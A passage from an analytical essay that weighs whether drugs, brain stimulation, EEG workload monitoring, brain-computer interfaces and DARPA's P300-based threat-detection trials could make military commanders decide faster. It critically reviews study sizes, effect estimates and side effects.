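Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If hands were the bottleneck, turning the cube would take much longer than studying it.

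The figure of 10 bits a second is only approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5, for choosing between signals in a laboratory, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Its figures for listening to English (13) and for speech in 17 languages (39) differ because the studies measured information differently. Even 50 bits a second would be tiny compared with the roughly one billion that the senses take in.

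The method counts only differences that change the outcome. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, and neither does the thinking that leads to a single answer. An officer who approves or rejects a shot therefore produces at most one bit per decision. The officer on the escort ship needed ten seconds for each approval, which is at most 0.1 bits a second, a hundredth of a good typist's rate. The officer could have entered answers much faster, but spent most of the time working out whether the object on the screen was a drone.

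Zheng and Meister describe another limit that may matter more to a commander than the number of bits. Deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time, while the eyes and ears process thousands in parallel. When two tasks compete, people delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of moves after another. Nobody knows why, but if this is a fixed feature of the brain, no display or implant will let the officer weigh two radar contacts at once.

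### Whether a faster link would help

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brains and computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They say people feel they have far more to express than they can get out because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, although they will do only one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could also reach by telephone.

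They also expect machines to take over activities that run at thousands of bits a second, and think people should then stay out of those activities, just as snails should avoid highways. This is similar to the argument that humans must leave the decision cycle, but it is based on neuroscience, not on rivalry between states.

The prediction about Musk goes further than the measurements, which all come from people using their eyes, hands and voices. Those measurements can't rule out that people form intentions faster than their bodies can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but expects the gains from better interfaces to shrink. More electrodes help at first by reducing errors and bypassing damaged nerves or slow movements, but the user still has to form an intention, recognise it as their own and confirm it.

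Jiang doubts that a much faster stream exists, partly for evolutionary reasons. Brains evolved to control muscles, which work at about the same speed in all mammals. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold as mammals evolved, but the timing of their main rhythms hardly changed.

Confirming an intention matters a great deal for weapons, because people think of words they decide not to say and prepare movements they then cancel. Suppose an implant detects an officer's impulse to fire half a second before the officer presses the button, and the officer would cancel one impulse in 50. A weapon that fired on the impulse would save half a second on each shot, but the officer would have cancelled one shot in 50.

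Jiang is also sceptical about uploading skills, which Vahle imagined for his pilot of 2040. A pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the learner would still have to practise.

### Drugs for tired and rested people

Tiredness is a more ordinary limit, and drugs can reduce some of its effects. Doctors prescribe modafinil to keep people with narcolepsy awake. *Sleep deprivation*, a review from 2026, cites an experiment in which 400 mg of the drug significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, such as the positions of three aircraft while checking a fourth. Modafinil has also improved sleep-deprived pilots' judgement of risk.

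But the drug doesn't replace sleep. According to the same review, repeated doses may not stop performance from declining as sleep loss continues, and could make people overconfident. That is a bad combination in an officer who has to decide whether to trust a radar label. Other side effects include headaches and nausea.

Cognitive enhancers help rested people less than tired people. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* describes a systematic review in which modafinil improved attention in rested people but did significantly more for alertness, memory and planning in tired people. Results in rested people also conflict. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a review of 31 randomised trials that found no significant change in memory, although some individual studies had found a change.

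Modafinil can make rested people slower, which is a drawback if the aim is faster commanders. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* describes an experiment in which a single dose of 100 or 200 mg raised healthy volunteers' scores on several tests of memory and planning, but lengthened their response times on tests of decision-making. A randomised trial, *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test*, also found slower responses. Other studies have found better performance without slower responses.

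A staff officer with ten minutes per target might benefit from slower answers if they were also better, but a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile would not.

According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, the drug may help weaker performers more than strong ones and may impair creative and flexible thinking. Armies try to pick strong performers as commanders, so commanders might gain less than the average volunteer. The captain in the strait needed flexible thinking when 40 drones broadcast civilian signals, a situation her rules didn't cover.

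Other stimulants have equally mixed results. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an analysis of trials of methylphenidate (Ritalin) that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control. The best case for drugs is therefore to prevent a decline in performance when people can't sleep, though a second shift of officers would do that better.

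### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak electric current through the scalp to make brain cells under the electrode slightly more or less likely to fire. The Air Force Research Laboratory produced one of the most impressive results in *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2016), which tested 20 people from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Ten received 2 milliamps for 30 minutes over the left front of the brain. The other ten received sham stimulation, which felt similar but lasted only 30 seconds. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

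Everyone did four tasks on one screen: watching lights and dials, changing radio frequencies, keeping a cursor on a target and managing fuel tanks. The work got harder every four minutes. When the workload reached 2.0 bits a second, the stimulated group handled about 1.29 and the sham group 1.04, a difference of 24%. Most of the gain came from the dials and the fuel tanks, which mainly test sustained attention.

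The effect is suspiciously large. The standard measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread among people. Here it ranged from 1.4 to 2.8, well above the 0.8 that researchers usually call large. With ten people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 1.3 or more. A study this small therefore usually finds nothing, and when it does find an effect, the estimate is very large. Detecting an effect of 0.3 as reliably would take about 175 people per group.

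The groups may also have differed before stimulation began. The stimulated group was already well ahead in the first four minutes, when the work was easiest. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that stimulation works quickly. But their main comparison did not adjust for how well each person had done in practice the day before, so the stimulated group might have included better multitaskers. They call their results exploratory and ask for larger samples.

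Attempts to build on the result have had mixed success. *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of stimulation and multitasking. Only two tested military multitasking, and both came from Nelson's group. Rao and colleagues used a similar set of tasks with a weaker current over several sessions. Stimulation again helped people watch the dials, and this time it also helped with the cursor, but it had little benefit on a memory task they had not practised.

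Other experiments in the review found no benefit, and some found harm. In a game that simulates a warship's display, weaker players made more mistakes under some kinds of stimulation, and stronger players were unaffected. In another study, the same stimulation made people quicker to switch between tasks in one test and slower in a second. Nadler and colleagues are hopeful about the technique but think the evidence is insufficient to recommend using it widely in training or operations.

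Defence researchers from Australia, Britain and the United States reached a similar view in *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025). They found 11 recent studies that used military personnel or tasks. Results for multitasking and visual search were mixed, and stimulation had no reliable effect on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In an earlier review, 26 of 34 studies had found some benefit.

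Better settings might make brain stimulation effective, but nobody knows which ones. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* pooled 93 results from 15 vigilance studies and found that most settings, including the part of the brain stimulated, had no clear link with the outcome.

The physical side effects are mostly mild. In an older review that van der Groen and colleagues cite, 39% of studies reported itching with real stimulation and 33% with sham, while headaches were reported slightly more often with sham. Skin damage can occur, and so can mania, mainly in patients with depression. Researchers have recorded side effects inconsistently and know little about what hundreds of sessions would do.

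Effects on judgement may matter more to an army. In *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement* (2024), Duffy, Feltman and colleagues gave 27 American soldiers two kinds of stimulation and a sham, in separate sessions. The current, duration and target area matched those in Nelson's experiment. With the kind Nelson used, men reacted faster on a test of sustained attention and women became better at telling signals from distractions. Both kinds improved speed and accuracy on a test of shifting attention, but the kind Nelson didn't use worsened working memory.

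Soldiers also took more risks under the kind of stimulation that Nelson used, and this was the largest effect in the study. The test was brief and asked them to choose between a sum of imaginary money now and a larger sum later, so the result may reflect impatience more than courage in battle. Still, an officer who watches the dials better but has become more impatient may not be better suited to command a missile battery. Tests of whether stimulation speeds up performance should also measure how often it leads people to fire at the wrong target.

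*The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) mentions that Navy SEALs reportedly tried a stimulation headset at five sites, and that it eased the effects of lost sleep. This is weak evidence without a published comparison with sham stimulation, because people wearing an impressive headset may try harder.

### Moving work away from an overloaded person

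A computer can also monitor the brain for signs of overload without altering it. Sensors in a cap or helmet record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and software uses the recording to estimate how hard the person is working. When the estimate gets too high, the software takes over part of the job, passes it to somebody else or simplifies the display.

According to Binnendijk and colleagues, the Air Force has worked on a pilot's helmet that uses cameras to track workload and stress and adapts its displays. Kamienski describes more recent projects in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*. The Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention by EEG, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet system to monitor helicopter pilots.

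Researchers have tested the idea on the same kind of tasks that Nelson's volunteers did. *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use* cites several studies that linked EEG readings to automation that adapts to the operator. The study itself found that removing and refitting the electrodes did not make workload estimates less accurate. This matters because an officer would have to put the cap on every day.

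An army may not need to read anyone's brain for this. In the earlier example of an officer with a growing queue of targets, anyone could see the problem without an EEG. EEG would be more useful in Hill and Gerras's chocolate factory, where the queue looks fine because the officer has stopped checking. But a log of how long each file stayed open would show if an officer had approved 40 targets in 40 seconds. A brain signal could help identify an officer who stared at each file for ten seconds without taking it in, which the log would not show.

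A useful trial would compare three groups of officers. For the first, software would redistribute work when EEG indicated overload. For the second, it would detect overload only from the queue and approval times, and for the third it would not redistribute work. EEG caps would not be worth using if the first group caught no more planted errors than the second.

Shifting work to a second officer or to software can give a person enough time to think about the remaining work, although it does not make anyone think faster. This makes it one of the more promising methods for checking, provided that the officer or software handles the transferred work properly.

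### Implants and headsets

An implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) gets clear signals from electrodes in or on the brain but requires surgery. An external BCI avoids surgery, but its signals are weaker and harder to trace to their source.

Zheng and Meister give benchmark speeds for two implants, one from 2021 that turned intended handwriting into text and one from 2023 that did the same for attempted speech. The table compares them with ordinary typing and talking, counting five characters as a word. The last column uses the earlier figure of one bit per character.

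| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, intended handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4 |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Talking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |

The speech implant was faster than the average typist and could transform the life of someone who can't speak. Newer implants are probably faster. But an officer who can talk would gain speed only from an implant that exceeded 160 words a minute without making more mistakes, and only if the officer could decide what to say that quickly.

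Cursor control matters even less for approving shots, because the officer on the escort ship spent only about one second in ten pressing the button. An implant that moved a cursor would be more useful to someone who had to steer something continuously while both hands were busy, such as a pilot guiding a drone alongside the aircraft.

Sending information into the brain is harder. Zheng and Meister describe implants that stimulated the eye's nerve cells with signals from a camera. After decades of work, all the patients were still legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since people use only a few bits a second of what they see. A ship's computer could do the same for the captain. "Helicopter, civilian, north of the swarm" takes about three seconds to say, and the captain would know it came from a machine.

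DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme set out to give healthy soldiers a two-way link between brain and machine without surgery. The reason, quoted by Moreno and colleagues, was a concern that conflicts may become too fast for people. But there appears to be no published test in which a healthy person used an N3 device to make a military decision faster or better. Such a test would need to show that the device works better than a good screen and a microphone, not merely that it can get a signal through the skull.

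### The threat-detection trials

The strongest military result came from DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme that began in 2008. DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) describes a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod that covered a wide area, and software that picked out possible threats. A soldier in an EEG cap then viewed the selected images at about ten per second.

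When people notice something unusual, their brains produce a signal called the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds later. The computer used this signal to identify which images had caught the soldier's attention. The soldier did not have to press anything or even be fully aware of having seen something.

In tests, the camera and software raised 810 false alarms an hour on their own and five with the soldier's brain as a filter. If each took ten seconds to dismiss, a patrol would need two and a quarter hours to deal with one hour's false alarms without the soldier, but 50 seconds with the brain filter.

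Sources differ on what a third figure from the trials, 2,304, measures. Engadget reported that the system without the soldier gave 810 false alarms out of 2,304 threat events, which would make about 35% of them false. DARPA reported 2,304 "target events" per hour for the system with the soldier, but didn't define the term. If they were all real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds, and a 91% recognition rate means the system missed about 207 an hour. If they included birds and swaying branches, it missed fewer. The fall in false alarms from 810 to 5 does not depend on which reading is right, but the meaning of the 2,304 is too unclear to use it to calculate an error rate.

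DARPA compares the 91% detection rate with that of existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars, which missed at least 47% of targets. But the new system also had a much better camera and new software, so the brain signal can't account for the whole improvement. DARPA does not report how many real targets the software found before the soldier looked, or how many of those the brain filter then discarded. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%.

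DARPA's account also has no comparison with a soldier who saw the same images and pressed a button. The brain signal does have an advantage at this speed, because someone who takes a second to react will press the button about ten images too late, and the press won't identify which image mattered. But the computer could show the last 15 images again, more slowly. A fair trial would test both methods with the same images and the same total time, then compare hits, misses and false alarms.

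People viewing images rapidly often miss a target that appears within a fraction of a second after one they have noticed. The *NIA Phase I Report* (2007), from an earlier DARPA project that tested rapid viewing on three government image analysts, lists this "attentional blink" among the problems still to solve. A soldier viewing ten images per second could therefore miss a second gunman just after noticing the first.

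The trials are still the best evidence that a brain signal can help people work faster than they normally do on a military task. They worked because the question was simple. A P300 indicates that something caught the soldier's attention, but not whether it was a gunman or a farmer with a spade. The method therefore shortens observing but not orienting or deciding, which come afterwards. Image software has also improved greatly since 2012, and current software might reject most of the birds and branches without a soldier's help.

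### Speed and understanding

Enhancement can restore a lost ability, keep a tired person's performance from declining, or raise a healthy, rested person's performance above its normal level. The case for enhanced commanders depends on the third, but most of the good evidence concerns the first two.

| Method | Best-supported use | Part of a command decision it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | Slowing decline in people without sleep | Observing and orienting, when tired |
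| Electrical stimulation | None reliable yet | Perhaps observing |
| Overload monitoring | Preventing decline under heavy work | The wait for an overloaded officer |
| Implanted BCI | Restoring speech and movement | Acting |
| Brain-filtered alerts | Exceeding normal search speed | Observing |

None of these methods has made a rested commander better at understanding a war. Modafinil may help a tired commander keep some of the understanding that fatigue would take away. The others could help indirectly, because an officer who spends less time on false alarms has more time to consider what the enemy is trying to do. But the officer may just as easily use that time to approve more targets, as the strike campaigns in Gaza and Iran suggest.

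A faster link could even make people worse at checking AI advice. Kamienski cites a study in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. Getting that advice sooner would not help them notice that it was wrong.

An experiment could overturn this fairly pessimistic verdict. Researchers would put several hundred officers through a simulated campaign lasting a few days, against an opponent who lies and changes plans. They would randomly assign each officer an enhancement, a convincing sham, or an ordinary aid such as a better display, a second officer or a night's sleep. They would time the decisions, plant false targets, and ask each officer at intervals what the enemy was trying to achieve and whether the original plan still made sense.

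If the enhanced officers caught more false targets at the same speed and noticed sooner that the plan had stopped working, armies would have good reason to take enhancement seriously. If they beat the sham group but not the officers who had slept, armies should let officers sleep instead. For BCIs, the most important result would be showing that a person could make two unrelated judgements at the same time, each as well as if it were the only one. People would then no longer be limited to one judgement at a time, and a faster link would have much more information to transmit.
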